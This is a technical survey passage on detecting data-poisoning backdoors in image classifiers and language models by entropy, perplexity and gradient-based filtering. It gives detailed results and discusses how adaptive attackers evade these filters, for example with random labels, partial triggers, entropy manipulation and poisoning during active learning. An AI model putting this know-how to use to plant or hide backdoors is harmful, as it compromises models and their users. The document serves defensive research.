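Before PSBD, two defences had treated low entropy as a sign of poisoning. Both followed Anti-Backdoor Learning, a 2021 method that isolates the examples with the lowest loss early in training and then makes the network unlearn them.

In *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) train two networks. The first, the Victim, trains on the whole dataset for one epoch. The defender then calculates the entropy of each example and rescales the values from 0 to 1. Examples below a threshold form the suspicious set, and from then on the Victim trains only on these. This strengthens its learning of the trigger and delays its learning of clean images, which widens the entropy gap between poisoned and clean examples. On CIFAR-10, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.2 over three epochs.

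The second network, the Beneficiary, trains on the examples above the threshold, so this part of the method is a keep-high filter. Two further measures deal with the poison the filter misses. One blends the most influential region of each image with the same region of another image, which tends to break up triggers. The other replaces the suspicious examples' labels with new ones from the Beneficiary, using the Victim's predictions to suppress the attacker's class.

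Zhu and colleagues added these parts one at a time, so their results show how much the filter achieved alone. These attack success rates are for CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate. IAB, which the paper calls Dynamic, generates a different trigger for each image.

| Attack | No defence | Entropy filter only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| Blend | 99.8% | 76.7% | 0.6% |
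| WaNet | 95.8% | 91.0% | 0.5% |
| IAB | 95.2% | 93.0% | 1.1% |
| Clean-label | 96.9% | 2.7% | 1.0% |

The filter alone worked against BadNets and the clean-label attack, but it barely affected WaNet or IAB. Zhu and colleagues say that enough poisoned examples escaped the filter to create a backdoor. Even when poisoned examples have low entropy on average, then, enough of them can look uncertain for the attack to succeed.

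Ying and Wu avoid having to draw a line through the middle of the ranking. After ten epochs of training, their method takes the 1% of examples with the lowest entropy as poison and the 1% with the highest entropy, class by class, as clean. It then has three uses for the data:

- It trains the network to increase its loss on the low-entropy examples, so that the network unlearns the trigger.
- It treats the high-entropy examples as correctly labelled.
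- It uses all the other images without their labels.

On CIFAR-10, the unlearning step cut the attack success rate from over 99% to less than 0.1% for all five attacks, although clean accuracy fell to between 46% and 71%. The last stage restored clean accuracy to about 92% or 93%, and the attack success rate stayed at or below 0.31%. Without the unlearning step, the final attack success rate hardly fell. The network had already learned the backdoor in the first ten epochs, and the method keeps training that network instead of starting with a new one.

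Ying and Wu also found that entropy picked out poisoned examples more accurately than training loss did. They attribute this to entropy using the probabilities of all the classes.

Their method hardly works against attacks with several target classes, because there is then no clear difference in how fast the network learns poisoned and clean examples. If the trigger shifts the label to the next class, the network has to recognise the object before it can apply the rule. Subedar and colleagues used this kind of backdoor, which may explain why their model was, if anything, less certain about the poisoned images than the clean ones.

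### Adding up entropy over training

The fullest version of a keep-high filter is Zhao and Wressnegger's Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection. A coreset is a small subset of the training data that is informative enough to train a good model. Zhao and Wressnegger noticed that standard methods for choosing coresets, which weren't designed for security, tend to leave out poison. When Blend poison made up 5% of the training data, coresets chosen by entropy contained less than 5% poison, but still too much to prevent the backdoor reliably.

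Much of the problem was that the standard method measures entropy only once, towards the end of training, when the network has fitted nearly all the data and the gap in entropy between clean and poisoned examples has become small. The ranking then depends heavily on the network's state at that epoch. When Zhao and Wressnegger kept 40% of the data based on entropy at single epochs, some of the selections contained little poison, but most contained a lot. Summing the entropy over many epochs made the selection stable and brought the share of poison close to zero.

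Summing entropy over epochs can help so much because it averages out random variation. Suppose clean examples have entropy 0.1 higher than poisoned ones on average, but each reading varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2. On a single reading, a clean example then ranks above a poisoned one only 64% of the time. If the variation were independent from epoch to epoch, averaging 40 readings would reduce it by a factor of √40 and raise the figure to 99%. Readings from neighbouring epochs are correlated, so the real gain from averaging is smaller, but the sum also includes early epochs, when the gap between clean and poisoned examples is largest.

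The cumulative entropy of an example x is

**CENT(x) = (1/T) Σ_t [H_t(x) − min H_t] / [max H_t − min H_t]**

H_t(x) is the entropy of the network's prediction for x at epoch t, and the minimum and maximum are over the whole training set at that epoch. The rescaling gives every epoch the same range, so that epochs in which entropy is high everywhere don't dominate the sum.

During warm-up, the network trains on all the data for ten epochs. The defender averages the entropy of the examples the network classifies correctly, then counts how many examples have a cumulative entropy above this average. That count becomes the size of the coreset, so the defender doesn't have to choose it. Leaving misclassified examples out of the average lowers it, which enlarges the coreset. On Tiny-ImageNet, this raised the share of data kept from 49% to 82% and clean accuracy from 38.5% to 61.1%.

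**Selection.** For another 40 epochs, the method repeats three steps:

1. Train on the whole dataset for one epoch.
2. Partly unlearn the examples with above-average entropy. The network trains on them with heavily smoothed labels, a lower learning rate and a penalty for moving far from its current weights.
3. Recalculate the entropy of every example, rescale it and add it to the running total.

With ten classes, a smoothed label gives 0.19 to the example's own class and 0.09 to each of the others. The entropy of this target is 2.27, close to the maximum of 2.30. The second step therefore makes uncertain examples, including any poisoned ones, more uncertain, while confident examples, which include most of the poison, stay confident.

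**Final training.** The method keeps the examples with the highest cumulative entropy and trains a new network on them from scratch.

The results are for CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate, averaged over five runs. Without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 95% of the time. The low-frequency attack adds a smooth pattern that is hard to see.

| Attack | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy after filtering | Attack success after filtering | Poison in the kept data |
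|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.5% | 94.4% | 1.0% | 0.00% |
| Blend | 94.5% | 94.6% | 0.8% | 0.00% |
| Clean-label | 94.5% | 94.5% | 0.9% | 0.00% |
| IAB | 94.5% | 94.3% | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| WaNet | 94.0% | 94.1% | 0.9% | 0.20% |
| ISSBA | 94.5% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 0.00% |
| Low-frequency | 94.7% | 94.1% | 3.0% | 0.19% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 94.0% | 94.4% | 5.7% | 0.54% |

An attack success rate of about 1% is close to the lowest possible. A network with 94.4% accuracy misclassifies 5.6% of images, and if these errors are spread evenly over nine wrong classes, 0.6% of images land in the attacker's class by accident. Only the low-frequency attack and Adaptive-Blend stayed clearly above that level. For Adaptive-Blend, 0.54% of the kept data was poisoned, which is about 150 images.

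On GTSRB, attack success after filtering was at most 1.5% for seven of the attacks and 7.9% for Adaptive-Blend. The older entropy filter did much worse in the same comparison. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues' full method left attack success at 96% for Adaptive-Blend and 57% for the low-frequency attack.

The smaller training set doesn't explain the improvement. In another experiment, Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned a training set of half the usual size and applied no defence. Attack success was still 98% for BadNets, 90% for Blend and 72% for WaNet.

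Under the WaNet attack, filtering by cumulative entropy alone left some poison in the coreset. Warm-up reduced the amount, and unlearning reduced it further. When less of the training data is poisoned, the network learns the trigger more slowly and the early gap between poisoned and clean examples is smaller. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a few poisoned examples were more likely to enter the coreset, though attack success stayed below 5%.

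The method also worked on a Blend backdoor that moves every class to the next one, with an attack success rate of 1.9% after filtering. This conflicts with what Ying and Wu found for attacks with several targets. The unlearning step and the longer measurement period may explain the difference, but neither paper tests this.

A defender loses little by filtering data that contains no poison. Clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 62.2% to 61.2% on Tiny-ImageNet. Because the final network trains on less data, the whole procedure took only 0.97 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet.

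Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that the method has no theoretical foundation. It is based on the observation that networks learn poisoned examples quickly, and an attacker may be able to change that.

### Unlearnable examples

Networks also learn other kinds of poison quickly, such as unlearnable examples, which are images altered so that a model trained on them performs badly on ordinary images. People can use them to protect personal photographs from unauthorised training. In a well-known version from 2021, Huang and colleagues searched for faint noise that makes the training loss as small as possible, so the network fits the noise and little error remains to make it learn the picture.

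The noise in unlearnable examples acts as a shortcut for every class, which also makes it detectable. In 2024 Yifan Zhu, Lijia Yu and Xiao-Shan Gao showed that very simple networks can detect these examples. Such networks are normally too limited to fit natural photographs well, so an unusually good fit to the training data is a warning sign.

A filter that keeps low-uncertainty examples would probably retain unlearnable examples, since a network should be confident about them. A filter that keeps high-uncertainty examples might not help either, because unlearnable examples work best when they make up almost all the training data. That leaves few clean images to keep, or none if the poisoning rate is 100%.

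### Where each kind of poison falls

Where poisoned examples rank depends on the score as well as on the trigger. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) ranks examples by how badly two models predict the given label, so its "entropy" is a form of loss. One model is weak and the other has learned from the suspect data. Poisoned examples typically have a high loss under the weak model and a low loss under the other. Clean-label poison overlaps with clean data under the weak model, and IAB is hard to tell from clean data. Examples poisoned only by changing their labels have a high loss under the weak model, but we can infer little from this about the model's uncertainty, which doesn't depend on the given label.

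The table shows where each type of poisoned example ranks by uncertainty. The entries for flipped labels and unlearnable examples are inferences from how these attacks work.

| Kind of poison | Position in the ranking |
|---|---|
| BadNets, Blend, TrojanNN and ISSBA | Low end |
| Clean-label backdoors with adversarial noise | Mostly low end |
| IAB and low-frequency backdoors | Low end by cumulative entropy with unlearning |
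| WaNet | Among the clean examples by dropout; low end by cumulative entropy with unlearning |
| Adaptive-Blend | Slightly towards the high end by dropout; mostly low end by cumulative entropy with unlearning |
| Backdoors that move each class to the next | Towards the high end by mutual information; low end by cumulative entropy with unlearning |
| Flipped labels on clear pictures | Probably low end |
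| Flipped labels on ambiguous pictures | Probably high end |
| Unlearnable examples | Probably low end |

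## Can an attacker control where poisoned examples fall in the ranking?

An attacker can partly control where poisoned examples fall, because they choose which examples to poison, how to alter them and sometimes how to label them, and these choices affect how uncertain the scoring model will be. The attacker may need no special effort to get past a keep-low filter, because most ordinary backdoors already produce low-uncertainty examples. A keep-high filter is harder to beat, because the poisoned examples have to be high-uncertainty and still work, and these aims conflict.

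### Backdoors with random labels

In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger measured the conflict on their own defence, which keeps the examples with the highest entropy summed over training. They assumed an attacker who knows the method and gives some triggered images random labels. Like WaNet's decoys, these images make the trigger harder to learn.

Random labels both hide a backdoor and weaken it. Suppose there are ten classes, a random label is equally likely to be any of them, and the model judges triggered images by the trigger alone. With 10% random labels, 91% of the triggered images carry the attacker's label and 1% carry each of the others, so the best prediction has an entropy of 0.50. With 50% random labels, the shares are 55% and 5%, and the entropy rises to 1.68, out of a maximum of 2.30. But the lead that the trigger gives the attacker's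 class over any other class in the network's raw outputs falls from ln 91 = 4.5 to ln 11 = 2.4. In the earlier frog example, a lead of 2.4 would outweigh the frog features only if the picture was blurred.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate. Each cell gives the attack success rate without a defence, then after filtering.

| Attack | No random labels | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
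|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | over 95% → 1.0% | 99.3% → 3.4% | 92.0% → 6.6% | 73.2% → 16.6% |
| Blend | over 95% → 0.8% | 95.0% → 2.4% | 85.1% → 3.9% | 64.7% → 9.7% |
| IAB | over 95% → 1.2% | 98.8% → 5.7% | 89.5% → 9.8% | 71.3% → 30.0% |
| WaNet | over 95% → 0.9% | 90.5% → 3.3% | 80.9% → 3.4% | 78.6% → 8.7% |
| ISSBA | over 95% → 1.2% | 94.1% → 1.4% | 89.4% → 3.7% | 65.9% → 18.7% |
| Low-frequency | over 95% → 3.0% | 97.0% → 8.9% | 88.0% → 11.5% | 71.4% → 24.0% |
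| Adaptive-Blend | over 95% → 5.7% | 65.6% → 13.9% | 34.4% → 15.9% | 33.1% → 15.7% |

An attacker who expects the filter cares about the figures after filtering, and those rose for every attack, with IAB going from 1% to 30%. Six of the seven attacks were still gaining at 50% random labels, the largest share tested, so the attacker's best result may be higher. The figures can't keep rising indefinitely, because a trigger doesn't predict any label if its labels are entirely random. Zhao and Wressnegger instead emphasise the fall in the figures without a defence, and conclude that the method is robust to moderate label noise.

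The trade-off therefore limits the attacker but does not make the filter safe. A success rate of 30% is far below what the same attack achieves on an undefended model, but may be enough for an attacker who can try several images. If the attempts were independent, five would give an 83% chance of at least one success.

The attack probably weakens because the labels contradict each other rather than because there are fewer useful poisoned examples. With 50% random labels, about 1,375 images, or 2.75% of the dataset, still carry the attacker's label. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, poisoned only 0.5% of CIFAR-10, and their undefended models gave the attacker's answer for 100% of BadNets inputs and 92% of Blend inputs.

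### Choosing which examples to poison

An attacker can also keep the labels consistent and put the trigger on images that are already hard to classify. Zhao and Wressnegger ranked clean CIFAR-10 images by cumulative entropy and poisoned the top 5%. This made the backdoors somewhat harder to learn. Without a defence, WaNet's success rate fell to 79%. The attacker's gains after filtering were small, with success rates of 11.7% for Adaptive-Blend, 8.2% for the low-frequency attack, 6.4% for WaNet and below 4% for the other four attacks.

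A more elaborate version retrained the model repeatedly and kept the trigger only on images the model was still uncertain about after poisoning. It did no better, and WaNet's success rate after filtering was 2% to 3%. The model was still clearly less uncertain about the poisoned images than about the informative clean ones. Once a network has learned the trigger, it can apparently classify even a difficult image with confidence.

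Mixing four kinds of trigger in one dataset also narrowed the entropy gap, but attack success after filtering was at most 2.1%. In another test, the attacker kept only the most informative half of the dataset and poisoned it, leaving the filter few easy clean images to discard. Attack success after filtering was still at most 4.4%, though clean accuracy fell by one to two percentage points.

Backdoor attacks seem to work better when the trigger is added to examples that a clean model finds easy. In *Active Poisoning*, Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2024) added the trigger to the brain-signal recordings that a clean model was surest of and changed their labels to the attacker's class. Compared with choosing recordings at random, this raised average attack success at a 5% poisoning rate from 83% to 91% for one network, from 68% to 87% for another and from 27% to 46% for a third.

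The reasoning is that a trigger strong enough to overturn the model's most confident predictions should also overturn weaker ones. However, choosing typical and varied recordings worked about as well, with success rates of 89%, 86% and 58%. Choosing recordings with low uncertainty may therefore be only one of several ways to improve on random choice.

### When uncertain poison still works

Some evidence suggests that the trade-off is not strict. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes an attack that optimises the trigger on each poisoned image so that the network learns it slowly. The backdoor still worked on 99.99% of triggered inputs, and clean accuracy was 88.2%. Slow learning alone apparently doesn't have to ruin a backdoor, but an example that the network learns slowly may still end up with low entropy.

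Adaptive-Blend points to a more general loophole. Its training images carry only parts of the trigger, at reduced strength, and the attacker uses the stronger, complete trigger once the model is in use. The network can give uncertain predictions on images with the partial trigger and still respond to the full one. This probably helps explain why Adaptive-Blend had the highest success rate after filtering in the original tests.

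*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* reports a similar pattern for a loss-based score. When the attacker randomly varied the strength and coverage of the SIG wave pattern, many poisoned images escaped detection, but most of these had a weak trigger. Whether such images are harmless depends on how many there are and how strong a trigger the attacker uses later.

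### Clean-label poison in active learning

In active learning, people label only the examples a model is most uncertain about, and the model then trains on those. This selects data the same way as a keep-high filter, but keeps a much smaller fraction. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* that an attacker can exploit this selection with correctly labelled images.

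Zhi and colleagues started with a trained CIFAR-10 model and a pool of corrupted test images that it misclassified. The model selected 1% of the pool in each of ten rounds. The attacker had the model's weights and could alter 0.5% of the pool, but had no control over the labels. The researchers added the SIG pattern to images of the target class that already had high entropy. They then searched among slightly altered versions of each image for the one with the highest entropy.

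Each column of the table is for a different number of search steps. The first three rows show what share of the poisoned images the model selected for labelling, and the last two show attack success on the final model.

| | No search | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison selected in the first round, by entropy | 23.8% | 75.4% | 84.6% | 89.4% |
| Poison selected over ten rounds, by entropy | 29.1% | 75.9% | 84.8% | 89.4% |
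| Poison selected over ten rounds, at random | 7.6% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Attack success, selection by entropy | 29.7% | 43.6% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Attack success, random selection | 14.6% | 16.0% | 17.7% | 16.4% |

Random selection takes about 10% of the poison because it takes 10% of the pool. In the first round alone, selection by entropy took the most uncertain 1% of the pool, which contained 89.4% of the poison. The attacker poisoned about 50 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so roughly 45 of the first 100 images selected were poisoned.

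The backdoor also worked when the poisoned images were made uncertain. Attack success was 43.7% when images were selected by entropy, and hardly more, 46.0%, when Zhi and colleagues forced the model to take every poisoned image in the first round. Correctly labelled poison can therefore be highly uncertain and still do about as much damage as this kind of trigger allows.

A clean-label attack based on adversarial noise did less well. After 15 search steps, selection by entropy picked 81% of its poisoned examples, but attack success was only 25%, compared with 55% when the model trained on all of them. Raising the uncertainty may have weakened this trigger, though Zhi and colleagues don't test that explanation.

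The result doesn't apply directly to a filter, for two reasons. In active learning, the model scores the images before training on them, whereas a filter's scoring model has usually already learned the poison. The attack also depended on access to the exact model, because high-entropy images varied from model to model. When the scoring model had a different architecture or different random starting weights, selecting by entropy took no more of the poison than selecting at random, even when the attacker used standard methods for making attacks transfer.

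A defender who trains a new scoring model on the suspect data should therefore be harder to attack this way than one who uses a model the attacker can download. The choice of score also matters. The attacker had optimised for entropy, and when the model instead selected images with the smallest gap between its two highest class probabilities, it selected only 35.5% of the poisoned images.

### Lowering the reported uncertainty

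To get past a keep-low filter, an attacker needs poisoned examples to have low uncertainty. Small changes to an input can lower a trained model's uncertainty without changing the class it predicts. Ledda and colleagues studied how far an attacker can push the entropy of a prediction up or down, and whether adversarial training (training a model on inputs altered to fool it) reduces that range.

Their theory suggests that adversarial training makes a model less confident. In a two-class problem, let z be the true probability of a class and β the amount by which an attacker can shift the model's probability. The best prediction for an adversarially trained model is then

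**z − β(2z − 1)**

If z is 0.95 and β is 0.2, the model should predict 0.77 instead of 0.95, which raises the entropy from 0.20 to 0.54. An attacker who wants the model to appear certain then has more uncertainty to remove. Raising the entropy also becomes harder, because entropy in a two-class problem is highest at the decision boundary, and adversarial training makes it harder to push inputs there.

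Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained models. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker could reach for an image ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, out of a possible 2.30. This range excludes one model whose result they consider unreliable. They contrast this with undefended models, where even small changes to unfamiliar images could make the model more certain about them than about any familiar image.

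The protection was only partial. In one test, CIFAR-10 models had to recognise images from unfamiliar classes by their high entropy, while an attacker tried to lower that entropy. For five of the six models, AUROC fell from 82–84% to 64–68%. For the sixth, it fell from 84% to 35%, so predictions tended to be more certain for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

These attacks were on finished models and used a single network's entropy, so they provide little evidence about mutual information. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* later showed that an attacker can also manipulate the entropy of Bayesian models. An adversarially trained scoring model might make a filter harder to manipulate, but it would also be less certain about clean examples, which could make the ranking worse at separating poisoned examples from clean ones.

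### An entropy test that a 2026 attack evades

STRIP checks inputs to a trained model rather than ranking training examples. It blends each input with many clean images, one at a time, and flags the input if the average entropy of the predictions is unusually low. It performed poorly against WaNet and Adaptive-Blend.

STRIP blends an image with others and measures whether the prediction holds, while an uncertainty filter measures how certain the model is about the unaltered image. Blending a clean image of a frog with one of a car or a cat obscures the frog, so the predictions become uncertain. A patch in the corner usually survives the blending, so the model keeps confidently predicting the attacker's class.

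Wang and colleagues built an attack that evades STRIP. A generator network creates a different faint trigger for each image, changing no pixel value by more than 4 out of 255. On CIFAR-10 with a 1% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs, and clean accuracy was 90.6%. Under STRIP, the entropy of triggered inputs was indistinguishable from that of clean ones.

STRIP probably fails because a faint trigger made for one image stops working when another image is laid over it. If so, the model could still classify the triggered image itself with high confidence. STRIP's failure therefore does not show that the model would be uncertain about these examples in a training set, and Wang and colleagues did not test a filter that ranks examples by uncertainty.

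They did test SampDetox, which perturbs training data to find and clean poisoned samples. It reduced the attack's success rate to 17.0%, compared with between 1.5% and 7.6% for the six older attacks.

### Which difference has to remain?

The case for uncertainty filtering began with the premise that poison must differ from clean data to do harm. Wang and colleagues give this premise a precise form. They assume an ideal model that predicts the correct probability of each label in the poisoned dataset. Let p be the poisoning rate, and let g be how many times more densely triggered images occupy a region of the input space than clean images do, before weighting by the poisoning rate. If clean images in that region never belong to the attacker's class, their formula gives this probability for the attacker's class:

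**pg / (1 − p + pg)**

With a 5% poisoning rate and two classes, this works out as follows:

| Density ratio g | Probability of the attacker's class | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.20 |
| 19 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 100 | 84% | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 0.09 |

At a ratio of 1, the poison has no special location and the attack fails. For the attack to work reliably, triggered images must lie where clean images are rare. The premise is therefore right about density, but low density doesn't necessarily make the model uncertain. Entropy peaks where the clean and poisoned labels are evenly balanced, then falls as the attack gets stronger. Mutual information is zero throughout, because the ideal model has the exact probabilities and so plausible models don't differ in their predictions.

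Real networks learn from limited data, so they can remain uncertain when poisoned examples are scarce, even where the ideal model would not be. The calculation also assumes that the training images carry the same trigger as later inputs, which is not the case in Adaptive-Blend. An attacker can reduce a visible difference, but often has to weaken the attack to do so, as the stealthy regression attacks did when they gave up some damage to stay close to the clean data.

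Li and colleagues look for differences between poisoned and clean examples that an attacker can't remove without weakening the attack. They argue that once a defence relies on a particular feature, an attacker can add an objective that suppresses it. They therefore start from the attack's success, which they treat as the change that the poisoned data causes during training. Poison must change the trained model to do harm, so its effect on training is safer to measure than the model's uncertainty about it. Measuring that effect directly requires retraining without the suspect examples, so defenders usually have to approximate it from gradients.

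Filtering by gradients worked well in one test on language models. *GradSentry* (2026) measures how evenly an example's gradient spreads over different directions. This score uses an entropy formula but does not measure the uncertainty of the prediction. The attacker knew the score, how the defender set the threshold and which weights the defender examined, and tried to make the poisoned gradients resemble those of complex clean examples. On three question-answering datasets, the filter caught all the poisoned examples, and attack success fell from between 66% and 100% to zero. On one of these datasets, WebQA, its detection scores imply that about 43% of the examples it flagged were clean.

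## Does the filter work on text used to train language models?

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An image classifier makes one prediction per example, but a language model makes hundreds for a single page, so a filter has to combine them into one score.

The most common score is perplexity. For a text of T tokens x₁ to x_T, it is

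**PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log q(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) )**

where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes at position t. Perplexity is 1 if the model was certain of every token and right each time, and it rises as the text becomes less predictable.

Suppose a sentence has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.4. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is 0.01^(−1/4) = 3.2. An attacker inserts the meaningless token "cf", which the model gives a probability of 0.0001. If the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 15.8. In a text of 100 tokens with the same starting perplexity, the same insertion raises it only to 3.4.

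Perplexity measures how well the model predicted a particular text, so it is closer to a loss than to predictive entropy. A language model also has a predictive entropy at each position, and *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a high value as a sign that the model is unsure which token to produce. This entropy does not depend on the token that actually follows, just as a classifier's entropy does not depend on the given label. If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to "Paris" and 0.001 to "Lyon" after "The capital of France is", its entropy there is low whichever city comes next in the text, but the negative log probability is 0.01 for "Paris" and 6.9 for "Lyon".

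The link to the loss is exact in instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with responses. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual loss as the sum of the negative log probabilities of the response tokens. Dividing this sum by the number of tokens and taking the exponential gives the response's perplexity, so ranking responses by perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by average loss per token.

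### Poison that reads badly

A perplexity filter discards the examples with the highest perplexity, so it suits poison that doesn't read like normal text. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes pretraining poison made with no attempt at stealth. A standard quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality, and the paper acknowledges that either the classifier or a perplexity filter could remove the poison.

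A defence called ONION deletes each word in turn and measures how the sentence's perplexity changes, because one odd token hardly changes the perplexity of a long text. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on two Chinese–English translation datasets whose triggers were rare strings such as "GF". ONION flagged every poisoned example and cut attack success from over 91% to zero, but it also flagged 76.5% of the clean examples in one dataset and 85.4% in the other. Chen and colleagues had set the threshold to zero, and most ordinary sentences probably contain some word whose removal makes them more predictable. Translation quality fell less than the loss of data might suggest, from 52.4 to 47.3 and from 48.8 to 46.3 on a 100-point measure of word overlap.

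ONION did worse in *GradSentry*'s experiments, which used it to delete suspicious words but keep the examples. Against rare-word triggers, it reduced attack success from 85% to 6% on one question-answering dataset but left it above 90% on three others. When the trigger was a biblical writing style, with no single odd word to delete, attack success stayed above 92% on all four datasets.

### Fluent poison

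Poison can also be more predictable than the clean data. Chaudhari and colleagues poisoned an instruction-tuning set with responses that had an advertisement slipped in. With 25 poisoned examples, or 0.25% of the data, the model advertised in 69% of its responses on the targeted task, and a smaller model trained on its output did so in 77%. The poisoned responses had an average perplexity of 7.8 under a separate model, compared with 14.1 for benign ones. They used a language model to write the poisoned responses, which may be why another language model could predict them more easily. They report only the average perplexities and didn't run a filter, so the overlap between the poisoned and benign scores is unknown.

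*Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that backdoored instruction data can have low enough perplexity to pass this kind of filter. *PoisonedParrot* (2025) found perplexity filtering ineffective against poison that makes a model reproduce copyrighted text.

In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), the attacker poisons the written-out reasoning that a model learns from. A perplexity threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones, so deleting examples at random would have worked slightly better. Other ways of finding odd text also did poorly in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tested three text anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge. Most configurations found no poison, and the best had an F1 score of 38%.

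Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, measured the whole ranking for three backdoors:

- In MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the trigger is an unusual format for the option labels, and the model learns to choose option A.
- In TweetEval, which asks for the sentiment of tweets, the trigger is any text about AI, and the model learns to answer "negative".
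- In FalseReject, a set of harmless requests that may sound risky, the triggers are certain health topics, and the model learns to refuse.

They scored the inputs with GPT-2, an older language model that had not seen the poison. They also scored the outputs by loss, using a model trained on the poisoned data for two epochs.

| Dataset | Median input perplexity, clean | Median input perplexity, poisoned | AUROC, input perplexity | AUROC, output loss |
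|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.7 | 20.7 | 41.4% | 2.9% |
| TweetEval | 233.1 | 59.0 | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| FalseReject | 92.4 | 34.8 | 8.4% | 0.0% |

The large gaps in input perplexity may have little to do with poisoning. For TweetEval and FalseReject, the attacker chose existing texts on the trigger topic and did not change their wording, so the gaps may exist only because GPT-2 predicts text on those topics more easily. On MMLU, where the attacker did alter the inputs, the ranking was close to chance.

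The loss figures are more informative. After two epochs the model predicted the attacker's outputs better than almost any clean output, as expected, since models learn triggers quickly. In TweetEval, 10% of the data was poisoned, so a filter that discarded the highest-loss half would keep essentially all the poison and double its share to 20%. Wu and colleagues suggest discarding the lowest-loss examples instead.

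Reversing the filter might not work in every case. The poisoned refusals in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* were spread almost evenly between the high-loss and low-loss halves of the data, so reversing the filter there would have done little better than removing examples at random.

### Entropy in text classifiers

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* directly tests predictive entropy itself on poisoned text, but for classification. Its experiments include fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative. The model outputs two class probabilities, so its entropy means the same as an image classifier's. The defence sums each review's entropy over ten epochs, keeps the reviews with the highest totals, and fine-tunes a new copy of BERT on them.

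After filtering, the attack succeeded 4.9% of the time when the triggers were rare words and 12.7% of the time when the trigger was an unusual sentence structure. Accuracy was about 92% in both cases. With two classes, every positive review that the model misclassifies counts as a success for an attacker who wants "negative", so ordinary errors alone would produce a success rate of about 8%. The keep-high filter therefore seems to have removed the rare-word backdoor completely and most of the sentence-structure backdoor.

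The same experiments compare this filter with an earlier defence, *SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which left attack success at 7.4% and 10.0%. SEEP also looks for poison among the examples the model is surest of, but it averages 1/(1 − q(y)) over the training epochs, where q(y) is the probability the model assigns to the given label. This value is 10 when q(y) is 0.9 and 1,000 when q(y) is 0.999, which magnifies differences between examples with high q(y).

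Ranking examples by confidence identified only some of the poison. In a preliminary test on film reviews, the examples that He and colleagues could reliably identify as poisoned were mostly in the top 5%, and going further down the ranking risked including clean ones. At the 20% poisoning rate they mainly studied, the top 5% can hold at most a quarter of the poison. They therefore start with the top 1% and add the examples whose internal representations are closest to these.

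### A gradient filter that uses an entropy formula

*GradSentry* (May 2026) also ranks examples by an entropy and discards the high end, so it is easy to mistake for a keep-low uncertainty filter. It works on the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the weights of the model's last layer, which turns an internal representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These weights form a matrix, and so does the gradient. The method has six steps:

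1. Calculate the gradient matrix for one training example.
2. Keep only the first eighth of its rows and columns, to save time.
3. Find its 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆. Any matrix is a sum of simple one-directional patterns, and each singular value gives the strength of one pattern.
4. Divide each singular value by their total, so that the results p₁ to p₁₆ sum to one.
5. Calculate the score −Σ_j p_j log p_j / log 16, which runs from 0, when a single direction dominates, to 1, when all 16 are equally strong.
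6. Draw a smoothed histogram of the scores for the whole dataset. If it has two peaks, discard the examples above the valley between them. Otherwise discard those above 0.7.

With four singular values instead of 16, strengths of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.51, while 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 0.92. According to the paper, poisoned examples score higher because they have to preserve the model's normal behaviour and also tie the trigger to the attacker's output, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

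The p_j in this formula are shares of a gradient, and they are not probabilities that the model gives to possible outputs. The formula for the gradient makes the difference clear:

**G = Σ_t (q_t − e_t) h_tᵀ**

Here q_t lists the model's probabilities for every token at position t, e_t has a 1 for the token that occurs and 0 elsewhere, and h_t is the internal representation. The formula depends on the target text through e_t, whereas predictive entropy does not depend on that text. If the loss covers a response of one token, the sum has one term, the gradient has one direction and the score is zero, whatever probability the model gave that token.

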